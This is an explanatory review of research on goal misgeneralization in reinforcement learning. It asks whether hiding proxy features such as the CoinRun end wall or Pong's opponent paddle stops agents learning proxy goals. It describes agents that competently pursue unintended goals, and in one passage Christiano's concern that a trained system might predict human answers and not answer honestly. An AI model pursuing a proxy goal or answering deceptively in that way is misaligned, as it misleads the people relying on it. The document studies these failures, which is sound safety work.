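# Whether hiding proxy features during training prevents learned agents from adopting proxy goals

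## What proxy goals are and why hiding features might prevent them

A proxy goal is something an AI agent pursues in place of what its designers wanted, because the two went together during training. While they still go together, the agent looks well trained. When they no longer do, it pursues the proxy just as skillfully. Researchers have considered hiding the misleading feature during training, on the reasoning that an agent cannot form a goal around something it has never observed.

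### Agents, rewards and observations

Much of the work on proxy goals concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. The agent is usually a neural network. At each time step it receives an *observation*, such as the pixels on the screen, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the *reward*, which the designers have set up to be high when the outcome is one they want. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward.

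The observation usually contains only part of the information about the environment. A game's software tracks the full *state*, including whatever is off screen, while the agent gets only the picture on the screen. In the simplest case, hiding a feature means removing it from the observation while leaving it in the state.

In a common family of training methods, policy gradients, the network starts out acting more or less at random. When an action turns out better than expected, the training algorithm nudges the network's parameters so that the action becomes more probable the next time a similar observation comes up. Write π(a | o) for the probability that the policy takes action a on observation o, and θ for the parameters. Each nudge is then proportional to

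A × ∇θ log π(a | o)

where A, the *advantage*, measures how much better things went than expected. The expectation often comes from a second learned component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come; the policy is then the *actor*. What the designers had in mind enters this formula only through A. If two different aims would have earned the same rewards in training, the formula does not separate them.

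### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent saw only pixels, and because the levels varied, it could not succeed by memorising a route. It learned to finish the levels competently.

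Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent went on dodging enemies and clearing obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, since it paid for coins and for nothing else. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in training, and going right was apparently the easier of the two to learn. (Follow-up tests favoured "go right" over "go to the wall" as a description of what the agent was doing.)

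The *intended goal* here is to collect the coin, and the *intended feature* is the coin, the part of the input that marks the goal. The *proxy goal* is to go right. A *proxy feature* is anything that correlates with reward in training but can later stop correlating with the intended goal, such as the end wall or the agent's position in the level.

The same team trained agents that learned other kinds of proxies. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, with keys scarce in training, the agent learned to collect keys. When keys became plentiful, it gathered all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. An experimenter can hide a wall by painting over it, but hiding the keys would interfere with the task itself, because an agent that cannot see keys could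 hardly learn to open chests.

### What counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or flails about. It also differs from reward misspecification, where the agent scores well while doing something unwanted because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward.

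They give two necessary conditions:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences, and these break down when anything changes.
2. There must be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it afterwards.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting both still does not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues think that depends mostly on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. They expect any proxies that agents adopt to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies rely on simpler features or because they occur more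 often, as keys do compared with opened chests.

An example from Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), suggests that agents can learn a proxy goal even when the training data contains enough information to identify the intended one. Their agent earns reward for eating apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters are almost always around early in each episode, and agents trained only on that period kept concentrating on shields even when no monsters were left. These agents had been rewarded in training for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. They still learned to pursue shields because doing so worked well enough in training.

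The word "goal" in all this carries no claim about wishes or inner experience. Langosco and colleagues treat a goal as the objective that best explains what the agent does, and they make this precise with an idea they take from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. Take a *trajectory* τ, the record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Perhaps a goal-directed agent produced it in pursuit of some reward function R. Or perhaps a "device" did, a fixed rule with no aim. The probability of the trajectory on the first hypothesis is an average over possible goals, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

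P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over the candidate reward functions R

P(τ | device) is the corresponding average over possible devices. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if, in the new environment, its reward is low and P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal R given the trajectory, which is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R).

Langosco and colleagues worked this out in full for a small grid of squares, where each possible goal was to reach one particular square. A policy that went to where the target used to be counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that found the target in its new place. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The definition therefore separates policies that competently pursue the wrong goal from policies that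 fail through incompetence. In an environment as large as CoinRun, the calculation is infeasible and it is hard to say what the prior over goals should be, so experimenters instead watch what the agent does and look for an objective that fits.

Several objectives may fit the same behaviour. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, only as an indication of how well some formal model matches behaviour, and the problem appears when one goal is more specific than another, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than simply winning it. Saying that an agent trained with hidden features has no proxy goal is therefore a claim about its behaviour across a range of situations, and someone must have thought to test the right ones.

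Image classifiers have a similar problem. A classifier may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not when conditions change, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows. Far more experiments have tested removing misleading features for classifiers than for agents. But a classifier only assigns labels and does not choose actions over many steps, so these results are indirect evidence about proxy goals.

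### The argument for hiding

The literature has no standard statement of the case for hiding proxy features. The rough version below combines a theory of how reward shapes an agent, a method for editing what a game-playing agent can use, and older ideas about AI systems that know little about people.

1. Reward strengthens whatever computation in the agent preceded it.
2. A computation can use only what the agent represents, which means its observations, its memory, and whatever it works out from these.
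3. What the agent comes to pursue is a product of the computations that reward has strengthened.
4. So a feature that the agent never represents during training cannot become what it pursues.
5. Hiding a feature keeps the agent from representing it.
6. So hiding a proxy feature during training prevents the agent from adopting a goal built on it.

Steps 1 and 3 come from *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. They describe values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by reinforcement events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward centre, which triggers *credit assignment*. This process strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding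 to meet the friend or telling a joke, and they generalise to other occasions. After enough such events, the person has a lasting inclination towards friends. The person need never have thought about reward, because the process reinforced thoughts about friends and jokes.

The theory offers a natural explanation of what went wrong in CoinRun. When the agent touched the coin, the update strengthened whatever had driven its actions just before. That may have included a response to the sight of the coin, a response to the wall, and a simple tendency to press "right".

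It is debatable how well a theory about people applies to neural networks. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, presents it as a research programme about reinforcement learners in general, human and artificial. Leon Lang is more reserved in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. He accepts that policy-gradient training roughly strengthens the computations that precede reward, and that a trained agent carries out those computations instead of trying to maximise reward as such. But he thinks the theory has not yet made enough concrete, formal predictions to count as a theory of how artificial agents acquire values, and that "shard" is defined so broadly that it is hard to derive anything falsifiable from it. The hiding argument needs only the claims Lang accepts, which are also the ones closest to the update formula above.

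Lang complicates step 1 by pointing out that in actor-critic training, an action is reinforced when it leads to a state that the critic rates more highly than the last one, even if no reward has arrived. The critic's ratings therefore determine much of what gets reinforced. It seems, then, that a designer who hides a feature from the actor must also hide it from the critic. If the critic still observes the end wall and has learned to rate it highly, it will reinforce the actor for approaching a wall that the actor cannot observe.

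Step 2 is close to a logical truth, at least in one form. If two states differ only in a feature z, and the agent receives the same observation o in both, then π(a | o) is the same in both whatever the parameters are, and no amount of reward can teach the agent to treat them differently. (For an agent with memory, o stands for the whole history of observations. The CoinRun agent was a feedforward network, which has no memory.) This guarantee does not apply if something else in the observation varies with z, because then the two observations differ. It also doesn't cover what the network will do when it receives an observation with z in it.

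Step 4 also doesn't match the definition of a goal, because the argument is about computations inside the agent and the definition is about behaviour. An agent that has never seen the end of a level can still run there every time if it has learned to press "right", and under Langosco and colleagues' definition that agent has the goal of going right. Step 4 is true if it means that a feature the agent never represents cannot guide its actions, but false if it means that the agent cannot behave as though the feature did.

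The closest published example of the whole proposal for a reinforcement-learning agent comes from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) and concerns the video game Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues noticed that the computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle, a proxy feature, instead of the ball. In their agents, one component turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. A second computes relations between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the player's paddle. A third chooses the action using those relations and, if necessary, basic properties of the objects. Because each of these inputs has a plain meaning, a person can remove one. Delfosse and colleagues propose removing the distance to the opponent's paddle,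 which they say forces the agent to rely on relevant features such as the ball's position. This argument optimistically assumes that an agent that cannot use the proxy will use the right feature instead.

An earlier, related idea is to hide information about people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gave reasons to be wary of designing advanced AI around models of humans. In 2021 Paul Christiano considered a more specific use of this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worried that a system trained to answer questions would learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly, as intended. If the system knew too little about humans to predict them, it might have to answer honestly. Christiano decided against the plan. He thought some information about people would leak through, since any human artefact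 carries traces of how its makers reason. He also disliked making safety depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated learner, which he compared to "security through obscurity". He granted that hiding would break his particular arguments for expecting the problem, and said he might return to the plan if he ran out of other approaches.

### Hiding is not randomising

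Hiding is easy to confuse with *randomising*, which leaves the proxy feature visible but breaks its correlation with reward. In CoinRun, randomising means placing the coins at random locations in some of the training levels. This greatly reduced the failure, even when few levels were randomised. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of such a level and finds no coin gets no reward, so training gives it evidence that going right is not the goal.

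A designer can hide a feature by deleting it from the input, holding it constant, or erasing it from the network's internal representation. In each case the agent learns nothing about the feature, not even that it is irrelevant. This can be an advantage where randomising the feature is impossible, for instance when the designers cannot build a training situation in which the proxy and the intended goal diverge, or cannot tell which behaviour to reward in one. It also means that training has not shaped how the agent responds to the feature.

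### Five conditions

Hiding proxy features works only if five conditions all hold. The first three concern whether the agent is cut off from the proxy, the fourth concerns whether it learns the intended goal instead, and the fifth concerns what happens after training.

1. **The proxy can be named.** Somebody has to know what to hide. Langosco and colleagues knew, having put the coin by the wall themselves; designers of a real system often will not. Other remedies ask for less here. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) requires no prior knowledge of the proxy goal, though it does require that the agent can train on levels where the proxy and the true goal diverge, with a reward that is reliable there.

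2. **The proxy reaches the agent through its input.** An opponent's paddle does. A habit of pressing "right" is a pattern in the agent's actions, and there may be nothing on the screen to delete.

3. **The agent cannot recover the proxy from what remains.** With the opponent's paddle gone, the way the ball comes back may still betray where it was. An agent with memory could count its steps and estimate how far along a level it had got. This is Christiano's worry about leaks, in a smaller setting.

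4. **The intended feature wins among what is left.** Removing one proxy leaves the coin in competition with every other feature that went along with reward, and the agent with the shields is a reminder that the right feature can be present, and paid for, and still lose.

5. **The result lasts once the feature is visible again.** Deployed agents generally see the world with nothing painted over. The wall is back, in observations unlike any the network has met, and if training continues from there, reward can begin to strengthen responses to the wall as it would have done in the first place.

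## Whether learned goals attach only to what the agent observes

The argument for hiding proxy features is that a proxy goal depends on the agent's input, so removing the input should prevent the goal. Several well-studied proxy goals do seem to depend on input in this way. Others are places or habits of movement, and at least one is a step the agent must take to earn any reward. Hiding works very differently on these other goals.

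### Features in the picture

The easiest case for hiding is a proxy that the agent can see. Langosco and colleagues tested such a case by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position varied between mazes, so no location or direction was consistently associated with the reward. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem, which matched its colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

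The proxy appears to be yellowness, which a designer who wanted the agent to pursue lines could hide by showing the maze in black and white. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found something odder.

The original test had a problem because the agent often could not see both objects. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 × 64 version, in which an object may be only one to four pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. So the agent often had only the gem to aim for. If it chose the gem every time the line was invisible, it would have needed to choose the gem in only 78% of the other trials to reach 89% overall.

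They therefore built a simpler maze, 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, and drew new objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking. A training run now took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 all learned to reach a yellow line. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets an agent's starting weights and training levels. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 test mazes. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

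An agent that simply valued colour over shape should behave the same whether the other object is a red line or a green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how computers store images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line perfectly in training using either the red grid or the green grid alone. A green line looks just like the yellow line to an agent that happens to rely on the green grid, but it barely shows up for one that relies on the red grid, which leaves the gem as the only familiar thing in the maze.

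By this account, a red line should also have divided the agents, but at first it mostly didn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours lean towards some channels more than others. With plain black backgrounds, the red and green tests gave much more similar results. Agents choosing between a red line and a green line now split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test also helped predict whether it would prefer the yellow gem to a red line (R² = 0.56).

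That still leaves much unexplained. One agent ranked a green line above a red line and a red line above a yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line against a black background, so only one colour channel contained information about the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, but for unknown reasons the agents split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem.

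This makes it hard for a designer to name the proxy before hiding it. People don't see a yellow line as "bright in the green channel", and the next training run may settle on red instead. Behavioural tests can also mislead, since an agent that picks a green line over a yellow gem appears to have learned about shape when it may only have learned to use the green channel. Showing the maze in greyscale would probably remove this ambiguity, because all three channels would carry the same numbers. But the designer would be removing colour out of a general distrust of it, without having found the proxy.

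*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts an anecdote about the same problem in biology. Rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, but they seemed to be using subtle differences in the paint's colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, this apparent ability disappeared.

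Some overlooked proxies are plainly visible to the agent. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving forward. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's decisions highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The timer goes up as the agent gets further, and the clouds slide backwards as the character runs forwards, so both track progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the same training reward. Blacking out the timer is easy once somebody thinks of it, but hiding the clouds would take more work.

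Language-model agents can also learn to respond to equally minor cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), factual questions came with a pair of answer tags during training, and the agent typically solved them by searching the web. Mathematics questions needed a Python interpreter. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool. A designer can delete the tags because they are text in the prompt, but first has to suspect that this formatting affects which tool the agent uses.

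### Places

The agent that went to the upper right corner of the maze, where the cheese had always been, was pursuing a location. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

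*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if training rarely includes situations where the proxy and the true goal diverge, a policy that pursues the proxy can be close to optimal by the usual standard of average reward. Training then does little to correct the policy, even though the proxy is sometimes wrong.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 squares at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to turn one way for the cheese and another for the corner, it usually went to the cheese. Three measurements of distance, such as how far the cheese lay from the fork, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese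 when it was visibly close, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. So this agent seems to have learned both goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal activations) tracked the cheese and were strongly active around its position. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same spot in both mazes. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze, but the agent still tended to head for the upper right corner, and squares far from the route there were harder to target.

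A corner is hard to hide from the maze agent because the agent sees the whole maze from above, with the corner always in the same part of the picture. Showing only the area around the mouse would remove absolute position, but it would also make planning a route harder. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell stars from moons in images where the two always appeared in different corners, and it learned the corners instead of the shapes. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken that shortcut. The maze agent's network is convolutional, but it also has ordinary layers on top that can treat different parts of the picture differently, which is probably how it can still use location. Even an agent that couldn't tell where it was might still learn to take upward and rightward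 turns.

An agent may also learn only a route. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a human-readable decision-tree policy trained in a small world where the goal was always at the top right and the lava was always in the same place. Reading the tree was enough to see that the policy had not learned to seek the goal, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck better fits Langosco and colleagues' description of a capability failure.

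### Habits of action

The CoinRun agent's proxy was a direction of movement, not the visible wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues concluded this by examining the agent's actor (the policy) and critic (the estimate of future reward) separately.

The critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level. Across 950 images from different stages, its value estimate was much higher near the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

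Then the experimenters made the wall permeable. An actor with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran straight through and kept going. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

It may sound paradoxical for the actor to run away from what the critic values most. But the critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantage A. In its simplest form,

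A = r + γV(o′) − V(o)

where r is the reward just received, V(o) is the critic's estimate for the current observation, V(o′) is its estimate for the next one, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (here 0.999). Suppose the estimate rises from 7.0 to 7.2 when the agent steps right. Even without any reward, A is about 0.19, so the update makes stepping right more likely. This happened over and over on the way to the wall. The episode ended at the coin, so training never covered what to do beyond it. By the time of the test, the updates had stopped, and the critic's falling estimate could no longer affect the actor.

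The test is good evidence that the wall was not the actor's destination. It doesn't prove that seeing the wall had no effect on the actor, since the space beyond the wall was new and the actor may just have continued what it was doing.

A simplified actor shows why a mask on the picture can't delete a habit of going right. Suppose the actor gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way (with a softmax function). Let the score for "right" be b + f(o), where f(o) depends on the picture and b is a constant. When the agent goes right and things turn out better than expected, the update changes b in proportion to

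A × (1 − π(right | o))

When moving right turns out well, b goes up whatever the picture shows. When another action turns out well, b goes down a little, but in a game where the coin is always to the right, the increases should outweigh the decreases. Because b is a constant that isn't attached to any pixel, hiding part of the picture doesn't remove it. A real network will spread such a habit over many parameters, and the agent plainly uses the picture to time its jumps, but part of "go right" needs no observation.

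An extreme example comes from *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which tested learning algorithms on *Sonic* levels. One of them, JERK, has no access to the screen. It tries out sequences of button presses, keeps a running average of the reward each one earns, and replays the best ones increasingly often. It scored 1,904 on average. PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent, averaged 1,489 when it learned each level from scratch using the screen image. JERK therefore learned to make progress through a level with every feature hidden, although it did not learn a proxy, because the reward was for moving right.

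### Painting out the end wall

Langosco and colleagues did not train an agent with the CoinRun wall hidden, so we can only infer what would happen if the wall still blocked the way but its pixels matched the background.

With the wall hidden, the critic would probably change, because it would need another sign that the reward was near. The coin is the obvious candidate, but any feature found only near the end of a level would work. The actor and critic share the convolutional network that processes the image, so one mask would hide the wall from both. Sharing the network might even help the actor, because it could use any coin detector the critic needed to develop.

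But training would put little pressure on the actor to do so. The critic's estimate would still rise as the agent approached the coin, and because the coin would still be to the right in every level, moving right would still earn positive advantages. Going right would earn the same reward as pursuing the coin, as it did before. Hiding would therefore remove the critic's proxy but leave the actor's in place. The agent would most likely run past a misplaced coin much as the original did, though the critic's estimate might respond to the coin as the agent passed it.

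### Proxies that the agent's own behaviour creates

In the examples so far, an experimenter created the correlation between proxy and reward before training began. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create such a correlation itself, an effect they call *policy confounding*.

In one example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns +1 for the correct goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent can remember it. While the agent moves at random, its location is unrelated to the signal. Once it has learned the task, it always takes one path after green and the other after purple, so it can tell from its location which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

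Suau and colleagues express this with the *do*-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a variable by force instead of just observing it. If L is the agent's location and π its learned policy, then

R^π(L = green goal) = +1, but R^π(do(L = green goal)) = ±1

An agent that reached the green goal by its usual route must have seen a green signal, but an agent placed there could have seen either signal. To test whether trained agents had learned to infer the signal from their position, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agents slip from one path to the other. PPO agents could then no longer choose the correct goal. In a second environment, the agent had to fetch a key and then open a door, and it came to treat being far along the corridor as a sign that it already had the key.

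A designer could hardly have hidden these proxies, because there was no proxy to find before training, and the one found afterwards was the agent's own location, which it needed to navigate. Broader experience helped in some cases. An algorithm that kept learning from a large store of old attempts did not develop the problem, though it did when the store was small. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones was enough to prevent the problem in the T-shaped maze, but random noise did not always work in the key-and-door task.

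Ordinary training methods offer some protection against proxy goals. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage function partly counteracts policy confounding by giving less weight to the state-action pairs that the current policy favours. This protection is incomplete, since the CoinRun agent was trained with an advantage function and still learned to go right.

### Steps the task requires

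In Keys and Chests, a game that rewards only opening chests, the keys are the proxy. They are visible and easy to identify, but hard to hide because the agent needs them to earn any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so each new key was nearly as good as a reward and collecting every key was an excellent strategy. The shields in the apple-eating example are just as hard to hide, since the agent needs them whenever monsters are around.

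The game shows the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen, and in the experiment the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those displayed keys. Masking only this display would stop that behavior. However, an agent without memory probably has no other way to know that it holds a key, so it could no longer tell when a chest was worth visiting.

### Why training settles on the easy feature

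In most of these cases, the agent could observe the intended feature, which predicted reward at least as well as the proxy did. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was visible on the screen. Work on classifiers partly explains why a model would still learn simpler or more frequent features instead, but how far those findings apply to agents is a matter of inference.

Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". What counts as effort for a network depends on its architecture, training data, optimisation method and loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

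Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named one mechanism *gradient starvation*. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the strength of the correction from a training example is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At the start, p is about 0.5. If an easy feature raises p to 0.99, the correction becomes 50 times weaker, and the network has only that weaker correction from which to learn the example's other features.

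One analysis considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has a second, with both features perfectly reliable. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%. In the same study, a network trained on photographs in which all the dogs were brightened and all the cats darkened scored 100% on altered pictures and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but brightness alone was enough to classify them.

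*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the analysis from the frequency of features to their strength, and proves, for a simplified network, that strengthening one feature can reduce how much the network learns about another. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to give the label. The networks, including larger ones, relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. However, a method in the same work that concentrates on the network's most important internal directions did get networks to use the photograph.

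More data does not necessarily help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. In a simplified version, let K be the length of a rule and e the cost of its errors per example. With n examples, the complex intended rule beats the simple shortcut when

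n × (e_shortcut − e_intended) > K_intended − K_shortcut

Enough data will eventually favor dropping the shortcut, but only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. Otherwise, the left-hand side is zero however large n gets. By analogy, training on millions of extra CoinRun levels with the coin by the wall would not push the agent to change.

Something like gradient starvation should also affect policy gradients. The update to the score of a chosen action contains the factor 1 − π(a | o), which shrinks as the action becomes more certain, and the advantage shrinks as the critic gets better at predicting rewards. Once going right works nearly every time, little gradient remains for learning about coins. This would fit the evidence from CoinRun agents. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an investigation suggesting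 that the agents' internal state did not represent the coin at all. The maze agent, by contrast, had 11 channels for cheese. The cheese's position had varied within a 5 × 5 region in training, so knowing the way to the corner was not quite enough to reach it.

A designer can list the features that predict reward, but has no agreed way to tell in advance which of them the agent will use. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how well it correlates with the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity is straightforward to calculate, but there are several competing proposals for measuring availability, such as whether a simple linear readout can find the feature before training starts, or how short a program would compute it. Prediction is harder still when training has several stages, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation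 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies.

### Which proxies hiding can reach

Hiding a proxy feature is most likely to work when the feature is visible in the input and the task doesn't require it, like the opponent's paddle in Pong or the timer in *Sonic*. Someone still has to identify the feature in the form the network uses, which took hundreds of training runs for the yellow line. Hiding may not work when the proxy is a location. Changing the agent's viewpoint can hide its absolute position, but the agent may still drift in the same direction.

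Masking cannot prevent a habit such as going right, because the habit can form without any input that a mask could remove. Discouraging it requires changing the levels so that going right no longer leads to reward. A mask can hide the keys, but doing so makes the agent worse at the task it is supposed to learn.

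## Experiments in which removing a feature changed the agent's behaviour

The opponent's paddle in Pong is a very favourable case for hiding a feature. It is a separate object on the screen, an agent can win without seeing it, and researchers have trained an agent whose input never includes it. Other evidence comes from imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert's actions. Such systems sometimes perform better when given less information.

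### How agents play Pong by watching the opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. A score is points won minus points lost, so it runs from −21 to 21. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

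That alone does not explain why an agent would use the paddle when it can see the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

The researchers found the problem by reading the rules of one of their own agents, which chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool, had not revealed this. Like the maps that highlighted the timer in *Sonic*, they show which parts of the screen matter to the agent's decision, but not how the network uses them. Here they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as they would for an agent playing sensibly.

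Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. Agents trained on the ordinary game dropped to about the level of random play. This happened both to standard networks that learn from pixels and to the team's own agents, which work from a list of objects.

A second variant, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible but breaks its link with the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this variant by overwriting values in the game's memory while the game runs, because the source code of Atari games isn't public. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the opponent's paddle stays at the height where it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

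An agent trained on ordinary Pong with PPO averaged 16.0 on the ordinary game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, so the variant is not inherently harder. A handful of human players did about equally badly on both versions (−13.7 and −12.2). Random play scored −20.1 on LazyEnemy, so the agent trained on ordinary Pong had kept some of its ability, perhaps because the frozen paddle still marks the height from which the ball set off.

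The following year, the same group tested more agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). They ran agents trained on ordinary Pong with six different algorithms on LazyEnemy, without further training. They also tested agents that receive masks, which are simplified pictures of the game's objects, instead of the raw screen. The scores below are averages over the middle half of 30 games.

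| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| PPO with binary masks | 19 | 12 |

The scores of five of the six agents that saw the raw screen collapsed. The sixth, IMPALA, hardly changed, although it was a mediocre player to begin with. Blüml and colleagues guess that its way of collecting experience and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test this. The two agents with masks lost some points and still won comfortably. All of these agents trained against an opponent whose paddle revealed the ball's position, so a strong correlation does not guarantee that an agent will depend on it. Even in Pong, an agent can learn to cope without the opponent's paddle when the paddle is visible during training.

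### Removing the opponent from the agent's input

Delfosse and colleagues used their concept-bottleneck agent so that they could remove the opponent cleanly. The agent lists the objects in each frame, computes relations between them and uses these to choose an action. In the experiments, the list came from a tool that reads the game's memory, so the agent did not have to learn to recognise objects. The researchers trained a small neural network with PPO to choose the action, then used another algorithm to convert it into a decision tree that a person can follow.

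The team deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which removed the distance between the two paddles and every other relation involving the opponent. This was safer than removing only the distance, because a neural network can recompute the distance if it still has both paddles' positions.

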